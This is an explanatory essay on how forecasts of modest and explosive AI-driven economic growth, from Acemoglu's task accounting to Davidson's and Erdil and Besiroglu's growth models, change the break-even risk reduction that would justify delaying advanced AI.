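# How modest and explosive AI growth forecasts change the case for delaying AI

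## What a delay calculation asks and which terms it uses

Delaying advanced AI means holding back the development or release of more capable systems, whether by law, by treaty or by the developers' own choice. A delay postpones the higher incomes, new medicines and other benefits of the AI. It may also give researchers and governments more time to lower the chance of a catastrophe, meaning an event caused by AI that kills everyone. The break-even risk reduction is the smallest fall in that chance that would make up for the postponed benefits.

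Its size depends on how much economic growth AI would bring, and economists disagree widely about that. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) collects forecasts for the next decade that range from 0.1 to 30 percent of extra growth a year. Daron Acemoglu of MIT expects AI to raise US productivity by 0.71 percent over ten years, or about 0.07 percentage points a year. In scenarios by Anton Korinek of the University of Virginia, growth reaches 18 percent a year. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, examined how likely world output is to grow by more than 30 percent a year. An economy doubles in 35 years at 2 percent growth, roughly the long-run American rate, and in under three years at 30 percent.

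Delaying AI by a year gives up little income under Acemoglu's forecast but a great deal under forecasts of 18 or 30 percent growth, so someone who expects such fast growth will want a much larger fall in risk in return.

### The break-even formula

Let C be the cost of the delay and V the value that a catastrophe would destroy. If the delay lowers the probability of catastrophe by Δp, its expected benefit is Δp × V. The delay breaks even when that benefit equals C, so:

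break-even risk reduction = cost of the delay / value lost in a catastrophe

Δp* = C / V

C and V have to be in the same unit and cover the same people.

If a one-year delay costs each person $20,000 in lost income, and each person's remaining life is worth $10 million, the break-even reduction in risk is 20,000 / 10,000,000 = 0.002, or 0.2 percentage points. If the starting risk (the probability of catastrophe without a delay) is 5 percent, the delay has to lower it to 4.8 percent. If the delay cost $200,000 per person, the break-even reduction would be 2 percentage points, and the risk would have to fall to 3 percent.

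Percentage points and percent are easy to mix up. A fall in risk from 5 percent to 4.8 percent is 0.2 percentage points, but it removes 4 percent of the risk. If the starting risk were 1 percent, the same 0.2 points would be a fifth of it. If the starting risk were 0.1 percent, no delay could break even, because the entire risk would be smaller than the required 0.2 points.

Regulators used this kind of reasoning long before anyone applied it to AI. LaTourrette and Willis (2007), in *Using Probabilistic Terrorism Risk Modeling For Regulatory Benefit-Cost Analysis*, studied a proposed rule on travel documents at US land borders. They estimated the expected loss from terrorism at $2.7 to $5.2 billion a year and calculated that the rule would have to reduce that loss by 7 to 13 percent to cover its cost. If the expected loss were half as large, the required percentage would double to 14 to 26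 percent.

LaTourrette and Willis also warned that a break-even figure shows what a policy must achieve but is no evidence that it will. Somebody still has to judge whether the required fall is plausible. The US Department of Homeland Security illustrates its definition, reproduced in IADC Lexicon's *Break-even Analysis*, with a security policy that would have had to cut the probability of attack a hundredfold. Officials thought that unlikely and rejected the policy.

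### Growth terms

Gross domestic product (GDP) is everything an economy produces in a year. Total factor productivity (TFP) is output per unit of labour and capital combined, so it rises when the same workers and machines produce more. Acemoglu's 0.71 percent is a TFP figure. GDP usually rises by more than TFP, because higher productivity makes it worth buying more machines. In the textbook growth model, with capital earning about a third of income, a 1 percent gain in TFP eventually raises GDP by about 1.5 percent. Using a TFP figure in place of a GDP figure therefore understates the cost of a delay.

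A more serious mistake is to confuse a level effect with a growth effect. A level effect is a one-time rise in output, after which growth returns to its old rate. A growth effect is a lasting rise in the growth rate. In AI Frontiers' account of the sceptics' case, electricity and computers had level effects, making countries permanently richer without permanently raising their growth rates.

If AI raises output once by 1 percent, the economy will still be 1 percent larger thirty years later than it would have been otherwise. If AI instead raises annual growth from 2 to 3 percent, the economy will be about 10 percent larger after ten years and 34 percent larger after thirty.

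The two cases differ even more in what a delay costs. Postponing the one-time gain by a year loses 1 percent of one year's output, and then the economy catches up completely. Postponing the faster growth by a year leaves output about 1 percent lower in every later year, because the economy never makes up the lost year of growth. At a discount rate of 5 percent a year, that permanent gap is worth about half of one year's output today. Although both forecasts are stated as 1 percent, a year's delay therefore loses about fifty times as much when the forecast is for faster growth.

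The AI Frontiers article mixes an annual figure with a ten-year total when it gives the gap between Acemoglu and Korinek as 25-fold. It divides Korinek's 18 percent, which is growth in a single year, by Acemoglu's 0.71 percent, which is a total for ten years. Putting both on an annual basis, and subtracting from Korinek's figure the roughly 2 percent the economy would have grown anyway, gives a gap of more than 200-fold.

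### The price of a risk, and when it falls

To compare lost income with lost lives, the calculation needs a price for risk. The value of a statistical life (VSL) is the money people give up to avoid a small risk of death, divided by that risk. If 10,000 people each pay $1,000 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying, they together pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. US agencies use about that figure. At that value, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, as Jones (2025) points out in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* For comparison, US GDP per person is about $86,000 a year, according to Gilson's (2026) profile of Jones, a Stanford economist.

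Avoiding a 1 percent risk of death can be worth more than a year's income because the VSL covers all the years a person has left. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023) spreads a VSL of $10 million over the 40 years that a 40-year-old might still live and gets $250,000 per year of life, about six times what an average American consumes in a year.

The VSL comes from choices about small risks and is hard to apply to large ones. At $10 million a life, avoiding a 10 percent risk of death would be worth $1 million, which most people do not have. This is one reason economists also do the calculation in units of welfare, where a number called risk aversion determines how fast extra income loses its value as people get richer.

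The plain formula, C / V, also leaves out a benefit of delay. If AI is going to kill everyone when it arrives, a one-year delay gives everyone one more year of life, even if it does nothing to lower the risk. In the example above, with a starting risk of 5 percent, that is worth 5 percent of $250,000, or $12,500 a person. The lost income also falls from $20,000 to $19,000, because in the 5 percent of cases where AI kills everyone there were no benefits to postpone. The net cost of the delay drops to $6,500, and the break-even reduction in risk drops from 0.2 percentage points to about 0.07. So when the starting risk is high, C / V overstates how much a delay must reduce the risk to be worthwhile, at least if the catastrophe would come soon after the AI does.

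Discounting means giving less weight to money or welfare the later it comes. At 5 percent a year, $100 twenty years from now is worth $38 today; at 12 percent it is worth $10. *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma 2025), a RAND study, estimated the value of having self-replicating AI workers one year sooner. The median estimate was 0.7 of a year's GDP at a discount rate of 5 percent, 0.6 at 8 percent and 0.4 at 12 percent. Discounting shrinks V as well as C, because a catastrophe also destroys future years, so a higher rate can move the break-even in either direction.

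A delay calculation also needs the timing of each risk. A one-time risk comes with a single event, such as switching on a new system, and ends once people have survived it. (Other names for it are "step risk", which the footnotes in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* trace to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and "transition risk", which they trace to Toby Ord.) An annual risk returns every year that the system runs. Jones's 2023 paper has a model of each kind. In the annual-risk model, a 1 percent risk each year adds up to a 33 percent chance of extinction over 40 years.

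A cut in annual risk adds up over the years the AI runs. Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, added a six-month pause to Jones's model and assumed that it would cut the annual risk from 1 percent to 0.95 or 0.9 percent. If the AI then ran for 40 years, the larger cut, 0.1 percentage points a year, would lower the total risk by nearly 3 points, from 33 to about 30 percent. Comparing the 0.1 points directly with a break-even for a one-time risk would therefore understate the pause's effect by a factor of almost 30.

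### Three different decisions

"Stopping AI" can mean any of three decisions, and a number calculated for one can be badly misleading if applied to the others.

One kind of calculation compares building the AI with **never building it**, so it counts everything the AI would ever have brought as lost. Jones's 2023 paper does this in its model with a one-time risk. If AI raises growth to 10 percent a year, the highest risk worth accepting in that model is between 1.9 and 35 percent, depending on risk aversion. Jones says in the conclusion that the analysis leaves out the option of waiting until the risk is lower.

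Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) starts with the same kind of choice. If people have 40 years left without superintelligence and 1,400 with it, launching it at once raises life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97 percent. This compares launching with never launching, so it is not an argument against a delay. A patient who would accept a very dangerous operation over none may still prefer to wait a year for a better surgeon.

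If AI is **built D years later**, people lose only what they would have gained by getting its benefits on time, including the lives of those who die in the meantime. Bostrom notes that about 170,000 people die every day, and advanced medicine might have saved some of them. The break-even formula applies most directly to this decision. Bostrom models the decision separately, with safety improving over time, and finds that the best delay is often zero and otherwise mostly under ten years. Houlden's six-month pause is also a delay of this kind, and Sytsma's figure of 0.6 of a year's GDP is for a one-year delay.

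A narrow-only policy allows specialised AI but delays general AI. People keep the gains from specialised tools, so the policy's cost is what general AI would have added beyond those gains. Sytsma simulated a "Tool World" and an "Agent World", in which AI can replace human workers and researchers entirely, up to 2045. Annual growth averaged 3.8 percentage points higher in the Agent World. Giving up that world until 2045 cost the equivalent of 1.2 to 2.8 years of current GDP, depending on risk aversion. These estimates are at the high end because Sytsma assumed that developers had already solved the safety problems and that the transition would go smoothly.

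Even figures from the same study may not be comparable. Sytsma reports that Agent World's GDP in 2045 is on average about 3.6 times Tool World's, but compounding the two average growth rates for 20 years gives a ratio of only about 2. A few simulations with enormous growth raise average GDP much more than they raise the average growth rate. Sytsma also divides the 1.2 years of GDP by the monthly cost of a delay and concludes that safety measures lasting 24 months or more would cost too much. But the 1.2 includes an adjustment for strong risk aversion, while the monthly cost is based on a plain median, so the 24-month figure combines two different measures as well as two different decisions.

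Jones's 2025 paper addresses none of the three. It assumes that developers will build the AI and calculates how much to spend on making it safer. The part useful for a delay calculation is the price it puts on risk.

### The order of the calculation

1. Forecast the growth that AI would bring. Modest estimates put it below about 1.5 percentage points a year, while forecasts of explosive growth put it at ten times the recent rate or more.
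2. Check that the forecast describes the AI that the policy would delay. An estimate for today's office software says little about the cost of postponing machines that can do all human work.
3. Work out the income lost to the delay, and divide it by the value of the lives at stake.
4. Repeat the division in units of welfare, because extra income is worth less to people who are already rich.
5. Add what income leaves out, above all longer lives and the people who would live in future generations.
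6. Compare the break-even with the fall in risk that a delay could realistically deliver.

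## How estimates of modest growth are made

Most forecasts of modest growth come from multiplying three or four numbers. An economist treats the economy as a list of tasks, such as answering a customer's question or checking an invoice, and estimates how many of those tasks AI could speed up, how much of that work firms will hand over to it, and how much they will save. Haskel and Corrado call this "task accounting". The result can be small or fairly large, depending on the inputs. The estimates they cite, most of them made this way, range from 0.12 to 3.5 percentage points a year of extra growth in labour productivity (output per hour worked).

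### Acemoglu's calculation

*The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2025) gives the lowest of the well-known estimates. Acemoglu circulated a draft in 2024, and much of the later work uses his method with different numbers.

The method relies on Hulten's theorem, under which a fall in the cost of running one part of the economy raises total productivity by the percentage saved there times that part's share of GDP. Suppose tasks worth 10 percent of GDP become 20 percent cheaper. The country can then make everything it made before with 2 percent fewer workers and machines, or about 2 percent more with the same ones. Further gains from people changing jobs and buying different things as prices move are small, because in a competitive economy workers and machines are already roughly where they are worth most. The estimate works well for small savings but becomes less accurate as they grow.

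For AI, the theorem gives a short formula:

TFP gain = share of tasks AI affects × average cost saving on those tasks

Acemoglu fills it in like this:

1. AI could speed up about 20 percent of the work in the US economy.
2. Within ten years, firms will find it profitable to use AI for 23 percent of that work. This makes 20% × 23% = 4.6% of all tasks.
3. On those tasks, AI saves 27 percent of the labour cost. Labour is a little over half of the total cost, so the total saving is about 14 percent.
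4. TFP therefore rises by 4.6% × 14.3% = 0.66% over ten years.

US GDP in 2026 is about $32 trillion, according to Conversable Economist's *AI and Future Growth* (2026). Acemoglu's 4.6 percent of that is about $1.5 trillion of work a year, which AI would make about $210 billion cheaper by the end of the decade.

The 0.71 percent figure that AI Frontiers and many others quote comes from the draft. The draft used a labour share of 57 percent, which makes the total saving 15.4 percent instead of 14.3 percent.

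Acemoglu then cuts the estimate to 0.53 percent. The experiments behind the 27 percent figure covered tasks that are easy for AI to learn because they have a clear measure of success. Many other tasks, such as choosing a treatment for a patient with several illnesses, have no such measure, and the right decision depends on the circumstances. Acemoglu expects AI to save less on these. His cut is about a fifth, as it would be if a quarter of the affected tasks were hard and AI saved only a quarter as much on them.

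GDP would rise by more than TFP. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse*, reports Acemoglu's estimate of the GDP increase as 1 to 1.5 percent. Spread over ten years, that is at most 0.15 percentage points a year.

### Where the inputs come from

*AI and Growth* (Aghion and Bunel, 2024) goes back to the studies behind each of Acemoglu's numbers. The 20 percent comes from Eloundou and colleagues (2023), who used O*NET, a database of the tasks in each American occupation. They judged whether a large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, could make each task significantly faster. They based these judgments on the models of 2023, with or without extra software built around them.

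The 23 percent comes from Svanberg and colleagues (2024), who studied where US firms would save money by using computer vision, meaning AI that interprets images. They found that at the costs of the time, it would have saved money in only 23 percent of the tasks where it could help. They chose computer vision because the data on its costs were better, but Acemoglu applies their percentage to AI in general.

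The 27 percent is the average of the gains found in two experiments from 2023. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that customer-service workers became 14 percent more productive in their first month with an AI assistant. Noy and Zhang found a gain of 40 percent among professionals who used ChatGPT. Acemoglu left out an experiment by Peng and colleagues, in which programmers gained 56 percent, because he thought its task was too narrow.

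So the estimate describes AI roughly as it stood in 2023. It makes little allowance for better models or cheaper computing later in the decade, and models have improved a great deal since 2023.

Better models would change the estimate mainly by widening the range of tasks that AI affects. Even if AI did the 4.6 percent of tasks for free, saving firms all of the labour cost, TFP would rise by only about 2.5 percent over ten years, so a much higher estimate from this formula requires AI to affect a far larger share of tasks.

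### Larger answers from the same formula

Aghion and Bunel do believe that. Their own version of the calculation is:

60% exposed × 50% profitable × 40% labour saving × 57% labour share = 6.8% over ten years

This is 0.68 percentage points a year, nearly ten times Acemoglu's result. Their exposure figure is three times his, their profitable share about twice his, and their saving about one and a half times his.

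The estimate depends most on the exposure figure, which has the weakest support. The figure comes from Pizzinelli and colleagues (2023), who looked at the human abilities that occupations require instead of at individual tasks. Two studies that examined individual tasks got 19.9 and 18.5 percent, and Aghion and Bunel don't explain why they prefer 60 percent. They also assume that a share of tasks is about the same as a share of GDP. With 20 percent exposure and their other inputs unchanged, the result would be 0.23 points a year.

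Their argument about the profitable share is stronger. Using 23 percent for a decade assumes that AI will not get cheaper in that time, but the cost of computing had been falling by about 22 percent a year. Svanberg and colleagues project that if costs fell at that rate, AI would become profitable in about half of the exposed tasks within ten years. If costs fell by 50 percent a year, the share would reach about 80 percent.

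Aghion and Bunel get their 40 percent saving by adding the programming experiment and using a later figure for the customer-service workers, whose gain had settled at about 25 percent after three months. Their estimate and Acemoglu's share a small problem, which is that a rise in output per hour lowers the cost per unit by a smaller percentage. A worker who produces 40 percent more per hour costs 29 percent less per unit of output (1 − 1/1.4). If the 40 percent is extra output and not time saved, Aghion and Bunel's estimate drops from 0.68 to 0.49 percentage points a year.

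They call 0.68 their median estimate, but it comes from one chosen set of inputs. The lowest inputs they consider reasonable give 0.07, and the highest give 1.24.

As a check, they also compared AI with earlier technologies. European labour productivity growth rose from 1.8 percent a year before the First World War to 3.1 percent in 1921–32, as factories adopted electricity, and then fell to 1.4 percent. In the United States, it rose from 1.4 to 2.2 percent as computers and the internet spread, and then fell to 1 percent. If AI is as important as one of these technologies, it would add 0.8 to 1.3 points a year for a while, but the comparison doesn't test that assumption. The figures fit a level effect, since growth slowed again after each rise.

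#### The OECD estimates

In *Miracle or Myth?*, the OECD economists Filippucci, Gal and Schief (2024) made a more detailed version. They estimated the gains in each sector and added them up, accounting for how cheaper legal or software services also lower costs for the firms that buy them. They found that AI would add 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points a year to US TFP growth, or 0.4 to 0.9 points to labour productivity growth.

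The OECD economists start from a gain of 30 percent on each task, close to Acemoglu's 27 percent. Acemoglu counts the gain as a saving on labour only. The OECD economists argue that a programmer who finishes sooner also frees up the computer and the office, so they count the full 30 percent as total factor productivity (TFP). This choice alone nearly doubles the result.

They estimate adoption from the spread of earlier technologies. In the 2024 paper, 23 percent of firms use AI after ten years if it spreads like electricity, and 40 percent if it spreads like computers and the internet. *Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies* (Filippucci, Gal and colleagues, 2025) adds a faster path based on mobile phones and a new estimate of how many firms already use AI. In its projections, adoption in the United States, Canada, Britain and Germany reaches between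 30 and about 60 percent by 2034. Firms count as adopters only if they use AI in their core business, not if they use it occasionally for help with an email.

Filippucci and colleagues estimate that AI could add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth in the United States and Britain. Their estimates for Italy and Japan are lower, at 0.2 to 0.8 points, because those countries have smaller finance, software and professional services sectors and their firms adopt AI more slowly. They note that information technology added about 1 to 1.5 points a year during the American boom of the 1990s, so the gains in their fastest scenario would be similar to those of that boom.

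#### The ECB, the IMF and Penn Wharton

The economist Tom Cunningham has collected many of these forecasts, with their inputs, in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (2025). The paper summarises three more from public institutions and universities.

Antonin Bergeaud estimated AI's effect on euro-area TFP for the European Central Bank (ECB), using the language model GPT-4 to assess 16,937 tasks from 220 professions. The estimated gain was 3.5 percent over ten years, which fell to 2.9 percent, or about 0.3 percentage points a year, after adjusting for each country's readiness to use AI. Euro-area TFP had been growing by only 0.5 percent a year, so even this modest gain would raise its growth rate by more than half.

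Misch and colleagues at the International Monetary Fund (IMF) expect a gain of about 1 percent for Europe over five years, or 0.2 points a year. Cunningham lists their main inputs as 19.9, 23 and 27 percent, the same as Acemoglu's. Those would give only about 0.7 percent, so the preferred scenario must use higher inputs. The IMF team ran several scenarios with different evidence on which tasks AI can do. It also estimated that Europe would lose over 30 percent of the gain if European rules halved AI's reach in the work they cover. On a gain of 1 percent, this is about 0.3 percent of output.

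Alex Arnon of the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, makes the longest-range forecast. Arnon expects AI to raise productivity and GDP by 1.5 percent by 2035, nearly 3 percent by 2055 and 3.7 percent by 2075. Arnon estimates that generative AI could affect 40 percent of GDP, that firms will eventually find it profitable in 23 percent of that, and that the savings from using it will grow from about 25 percent now to 40 percent. Multiplying these gives the 2075 figure, 0.40 × 0.23 × 0.40 = 3.7%. The 2035 figure is lower because only 40 to 50 percent of workers will be using AI by then and the savings will still be growing. AI's contribution to annual growth peaks at 0.2 percentage points in 2032 and averages less than 0.05 points between 2055 and 2075.

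| Estimate | Work exposed to AI | Share of it where firms use AI | Saving on that work | Total gain | Points a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu, US | 20% | 23% | 27% of labour cost | 0.66% in ten years | 0.07 (TFP) |
| Aghion and Bunel | 60% | 50% | 40% of labour cost | 6.8% in ten years | 0.68 (TFP) |
| OECD 2024, US (Filippucci and colleagues) | 11% in farming to about 50% in finance and IT | 23–40% | 30% of all costs | about 2.5–6% in ten years | 0.25–0.6 (TFP) |
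| OECD 2025, US and UK (Filippucci and colleagues) | 10–30% in manual sectors, 50–80% in knowledge services | 30% to about 60% | 30% of all costs | about 4–13% in ten years | 0.4–1.3 (labour productivity) |
| ECB, euro area (Cunningham) | 16,937 tasks assessed with GPT-4 | lower in less prepared countries | – | 2.9% in ten years | 0.3 (TFP) |
| IMF, Europe (Cunningham) | 20%, varied by scenario | 23% | 27% of labour cost | about 1% in five years | 0.2 |
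| Penn Wharton, US (Cunningham) | 40% | 23% | 25%, rising to 40% | 1.5% by 2035 | 0.15 |

These seven estimates are not independent. Four of the rows use the 23 percent from the computer-vision study, and most of the savings figures are based on the same few experiments from 2023. Some forecasts on Cunningham's list are even less independent. Economists at the Bank for International Settlements, for example, assumed, rather than estimated, that AI would add 1.5 points a year to productivity growth, partly because Goldman Sachs had given that figure. They then worked out what this would do to output and inflation.

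### Ten-year totals and annual rates

Acemoglu's draft figure of 0.71 percent is a total for ten years, while Aghion and Bunel's 0.68 points is an annual rate. Reading the ten-year total as an annual rate, as AI Frontiers did, is the usual mistake with these estimates. Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) warned against it as soon as the draft came out, though its author would have found 0.71 points a year plausible. In a delay calculation, the mistake makes the growth lost to a delay look about ten times as large as Acemoglu's forecast implies.

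The opposite mistake is to read an annual gain as the total gain. Conversable Economist calculates that the OECD's highest estimate, 1.3 percentage points a year, would make the US economy $416 billion larger after one year than it would otherwise have been, and at least $4.16 trillion, or 13 percent, larger after ten. Acemoglu's estimate of a 1 to 1.5 percent gain in GDP covers the full ten years and comes to between $320 billion and $480 billion.

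It also matters whether a figure is for TFP or for labour productivity. The OECD's labour productivity figures are about one and a half times its TFP figures, the same ratio as for GDP. At that ratio, Acemoglu's TFP figure of 0.07 becomes about 0.1 for labour productivity, and Aghion and Bunel's 0.68 becomes about 1.

### Estimates from 2026

The OECD team's estimates of AI's contribution to US TFP growth have risen, from 0.25–0.6 points in 2024 to 0.3–0.7 in *Opportunities and Risks of Artificial Intelligence for Productivity* (Filippucci, Gal and colleagues, 2025). The newest version, *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence* (Filippucci, Gal and Schief, 2026), covers 65 American industries and finds gains of up to 0.9 points. The 2025 range for the G7 already reached almost that level, since its top figure of 1.3 points of labour productivity corresponds to nearly 0.9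 points of TFP. Another OECD paper, *AI meets trade* (2026), adds trade between countries and again finds that the gains vary widely from one country to the next.

Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, has tried replacing expert guesses with records of what people use Claude for. *AI Economics* (2026) compares the result with Acemoglu's. Both use the same accounting framework, but Anthropic gets 0.7 to 1.8 points a year. Actual use is better evidence than a guess about what a model might do. But people bring Claude the tasks it is good at, and Anthropic sells Claude, so the figure is more likely to be too high than too low.

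Jonathan Haskel has also used a method that projects recent investment in software, data and research forward and estimates what it will add to output, according to MS2Discovery's talk announcement, *Distinguished Visiting Speaker AI as an Innovation*. The method gives labour productivity gains of up to 1 percentage point a year in the United States and about 0.3 in Europe. Because it doesn't reuse the task estimates, it supports the middle of the modest range better than another task-based estimate would.

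In February 2026, the US Congressional Budget Office added an AI productivity gain to its baseline forecast for the first time, according to CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*. If higher productivity turns out to be temporary, federal borrowing could be about $2.2 trillion higher over ten years.

Acemoglu's forecast has hardly changed. Hemmadi (2026) reports in *Any ‘huge productivity boom’ from AI will take longer than tech expects* that in April 2026 Acemoglu said widespread automation would not come in the next few years, contrary to predictions by the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI. In June he told Lichtenberg that he expected a TFP gain of about 0.55 percent over the next decade, with AI profitably automating about 5 percent of tasks. The April 2024 draft already gave the 0.55 percent figure, and he now applies it to a decade that starts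 two years later, after several new generations of models. He reasons that most studies of AI at work still test easy, well-defined tasks, which he thinks make up too little of the economy.

### What the formula leaves out

Task accounting measures savings on work that people already do, so it leaves out medicines and services that nobody could provide before. Arnon warns that the Penn Wharton projections omit new products and improvements in quality. Acemoglu agrees that these could bring the larger benefits, and told Lichtenberg that AI would help workers most by letting them do things they could not do before. But he also points out in his paper that some new tasks, such as designing algorithms to manipulate people online, may do more harm than good, in which case adding them to GDP would overstate the benefit.

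Faster science is probably the bigger omission. Aghion and Bunel leave it out too, so they say their estimate of 0.68 may be a lower bound. The essay *Contra Acemoglu on AI* criticises Acemoglu for claiming to cover AI's effect on the whole economy but dismissing the most important channels in a single sentence. It argues that productivity growth could double just because more fields of research rely on heavy computing. Labour productivity in OECD countries has been growing by about 1 to 1.5 percent a year, so doubling that would add at least ten times as much as Acemoglu's estimate.

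In a 2023 forecast, also in Cunningham's collection, Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek assume that AI makes office and other knowledge workers 30 percent more productive and that these workers produce 60 percent of output, which gives a one-time gain of 18 percent over ten years. They also add one percentage point to annual growth for faster innovation. After twenty years output has nearly doubled, compared with a rise of about a third without AI. The 18 percent is high because it includes no discount for firms that don't adopt AI.

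The formula also works less well for AI that does whole jobs. In the experiments, people worked faster with an AI assistant. An AI that replaced a worker would save the entire wage, and a company could add to its workforce by running as many copies as its computers allowed. Hulten's theorem is also less accurate for savings that large, because they change which parts of the economy matter most. Acemoglu accepts the basic point. He told Lichtenberg that for really large gains from automation, "we really, really need something close to AGI" (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do nearly everything a human mind can), but he doubts that AGI will arrive soon. So he and his critics disagree much more about what AI will be able to do than about how much such AI would be worth.

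He defends the estimate by saying that it covers only ten years. New technologies take a long time to raise productivity. Electricity took about thirty years, because factories had to be rebuilt around it, and a list of promising new materials is of little use until somebody has tested them in a laboratory. The IMF team shortened its own forecast to five years because its framework can't capture longer-term transformations. But the comparison with electricity depends on when AI's thirty years began. Aghion and Bunel count from the rise of machine learning in the 1990s, which would mean they are nearly over.

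Ten years is also a short period for judging a delay. Task accounting produces a level effect, and little is lost by postponing it, but faster science could have a growth effect, which would make a delay much more harmful. Leaving science out may therefore barely affect the accuracy of a forecast for 2034 and still greatly understate the losses from a delay.

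## How forecasts of explosive growth are made

Acemoglu's formula adds up the savings from using AI for work people already do. Forecasts of explosive growth, usually meaning 30 percent a year or more, start from a far more capable AI that can do nearly any job. Growth could then speed up in two ways. Machines may replace labour, so that investment can expand the workforce just as it expands capital. AI may also produce ideas that raise output, and the extra output pays for more AI, which produces more ideas.

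### When machines replace labour

An economy can build more capital (machines, buildings and computers) by reinvesting part of what it produces, but this doesn't give it more people. Each extra machine therefore adds less output than the one before. In Davidson's example, an economy that keeps adding laptops eventually has nobody left to use the next one.

With AI that could do any job, the economy could build the users as well. In the simplest model:

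output = A × K

growth rate = s × A − δ

K is the value of all machines, including AI workers. A is what a dollar's worth of machines produces in a year, s is the share of output that the economy reinvests, and δ is the share of machines that wear out each year.

Suppose each dollar's worth of machines produces 50 cents of output a year, the economy reinvests 30 percent of its output, and 5 percent of the machines wear out each year. The economy then grows by 0.3 × 0.5 − 0.05 = 10 percent a year, much faster than today. This is exponential growth. The rate stays at 10 percent because twice as many machines produce twice the output, which pays for twice as many new machines. To reach 30 percent with the same reinvestment, each dollar's worth of machines would have to produce about $1.17 a year.

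Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, put actual prices into a growth model in which AI workers still need ordinary capital. Based on an estimate of how much computing a human brain does, a $30,000 AI chip does the work of about two brains, so an AI worker costs about $15,000. In the model, growth then passes 30 percent if the economy reinvests at least a fifth of its output, as Western countries have often done.

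The result depends heavily on that price. If the brain does ten times as much computing, which is at the high end of the estimates, an AI worker costs $150,000, and the same model gives growth of only about 6 percent. Erdil and Besiroglu also leave out robots. An industrial robot costs about $100,000, and if every AI worker needed one, growth would be about 7 percent. But the price of computing has been halving roughly every two and a half years. At that rate, chip costs would fall tenfold in a little over eight years.

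Adding workers also doesn't automatically improve products. If the human population stays the same, growth from AI workers has to come from making each person richer, and without new inventions that could mean only more of the same goods. Erdil and Besiroglu accept that this makes explosive growth harder, but they answer that raising everyone in a country to the living standard of its richest residents would multiply its output many times without any new technology.

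### When AI produces ideas

Any number of factories can use the same invention at once. If an economy doubles its workers and machines, it can double its output by building a copy of everything it has. If its technology has improved in the meantime, output more than doubles. Erdil and Besiroglu write this as:

output = A × K^β

growth rate of A ∝ I^λ / A^φ

Here A is the level of technology, K stands for everything the economy can build, and I is research effort. The exponent β measures how much output rises when K does, and at β = 1 doubling K doubles output. λ measures how much extra research effort speeds up progress, and φ how quickly ideas get harder to find. Growth accelerates if:

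λ/φ + β > 1

If the sum is 1, growth is exponential. If it is less than 1, growth slows unless something outside the loop, such as the human population, keeps increasing.

Erdil and Besiroglu take a value of 0.32 for λ/φ from a study of US productivity by Bloom and colleagues, which means that doubling research effort eventually raises productivity by about 25 percent. Today the economy can build capital but not workers, so β is only about 0.3. λ/φ and β add up to about 0.62, which is too low for growth to accelerate. If AI could replace workers, β would be close to 1 and the sum would be about 1.3, which is high enough for growth to accelerate.

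Suppose the stock of machines and AI workers first takes ten years to double. If research keeps pace, technology is then 25 percent better, so the next doubling takes eight years, the one after that 6.4, and so on. The seventh doubling starts in year 37 and takes only 2.6 years, which is growth of 30 percent a year. The doubling times add up to 50 years, so the model predicts infinite output in year 50. That is impossible, so the model must fail before then. Davidson argues that a model can still describe the years before it breaks down.

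β can also fall short of 1, because nobody can build more land. With λ/φ at 0.32, growth still accelerates as long as β is above 0.68. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that the world could use about 1,000 times as much energy as it does now and build on nearly 100 times as much land. Room for a hundredfold expansion would last about 18 years at 30 percent growth. Such limits would therefore end an explosion without preventing it.

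### Davidson's estimate from history

Davidson's main evidence that ideas can speed up growth is that they seem to have done so before. World output grew by about 0.03 percent a year in 5000 BCE, 0.3 percent in 1400 and 3 percent soon after 1900. For most of that time, better technology produced more food, which supported more people, who had more ideas. Around 1880, families in the richest countries began having fewer children as incomes rose, and growth in those countries then settled at about 2 percent a year per person. With AI workers, more output would again lead to more labour, and so to more ideas.

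David Roodman fitted a curve to this history and found that it reaches infinity in 2047, with a median date of 2043 for the first year of 30 percent growth. Davidson doesn't accept those dates, because the curve assumes that the population still grows with output. He uses the history only to judge what would happen if AI replaced workers. He thinks there is a more than 30 percent chance that such AI arrives in time for explosive growth by 2100, and a more than one in three chance of explosive growth if it does. Together, these put the probability of explosive growth by 2100 at more than 10 percent.

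The figures for ancient growth are very uncertain, and many economists think growth rose in a single step around the Industrial Revolution. Michael Kremer found some evidence for the ideas loop by comparing five regions that had long been cut off from one another. Their levels of technology in 1500 ranked in the same order as their populations in 10,000 BCE. But five regions is a small sample, and they differed in other ways too. Eurasia, for example, started with better crops and animals.

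The estimate of a 30 percent chance of sufficiently advanced AI dates from 2021, and AI has improved greatly since. Someone who now thinks such AI is almost certain to arrive this century would conclude from Davidson's reasoning that explosive growth has at least a one-in-three chance.

### Three more forecasts and their assumptions

Erdil and Besiroglu think explosive growth this century is about as likely as not if AI can do most or all of the work in the economy. They consider any probability under 20 percent unreasonably low. In their introduction, they give the same even odds to automation and explosive growth both happening, which is a stronger claim and matches the first only if automation is nearly certain. They have since founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work, so they have a commercial interest in whether these forecasts are right.

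*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) ranks tasks by how much computing they require. AI can do every task below a threshold, and the threshold rises exponentially. In the baseline AGI scenario, the hardest human task requires a finite amount of computing, so AI can do every task within 20 years. According to Cunningham, growth then reaches about 18 percent a year and wages fall by about 85 percent. If there is no upper limit on the computing that tasks require, some work always remains for people.

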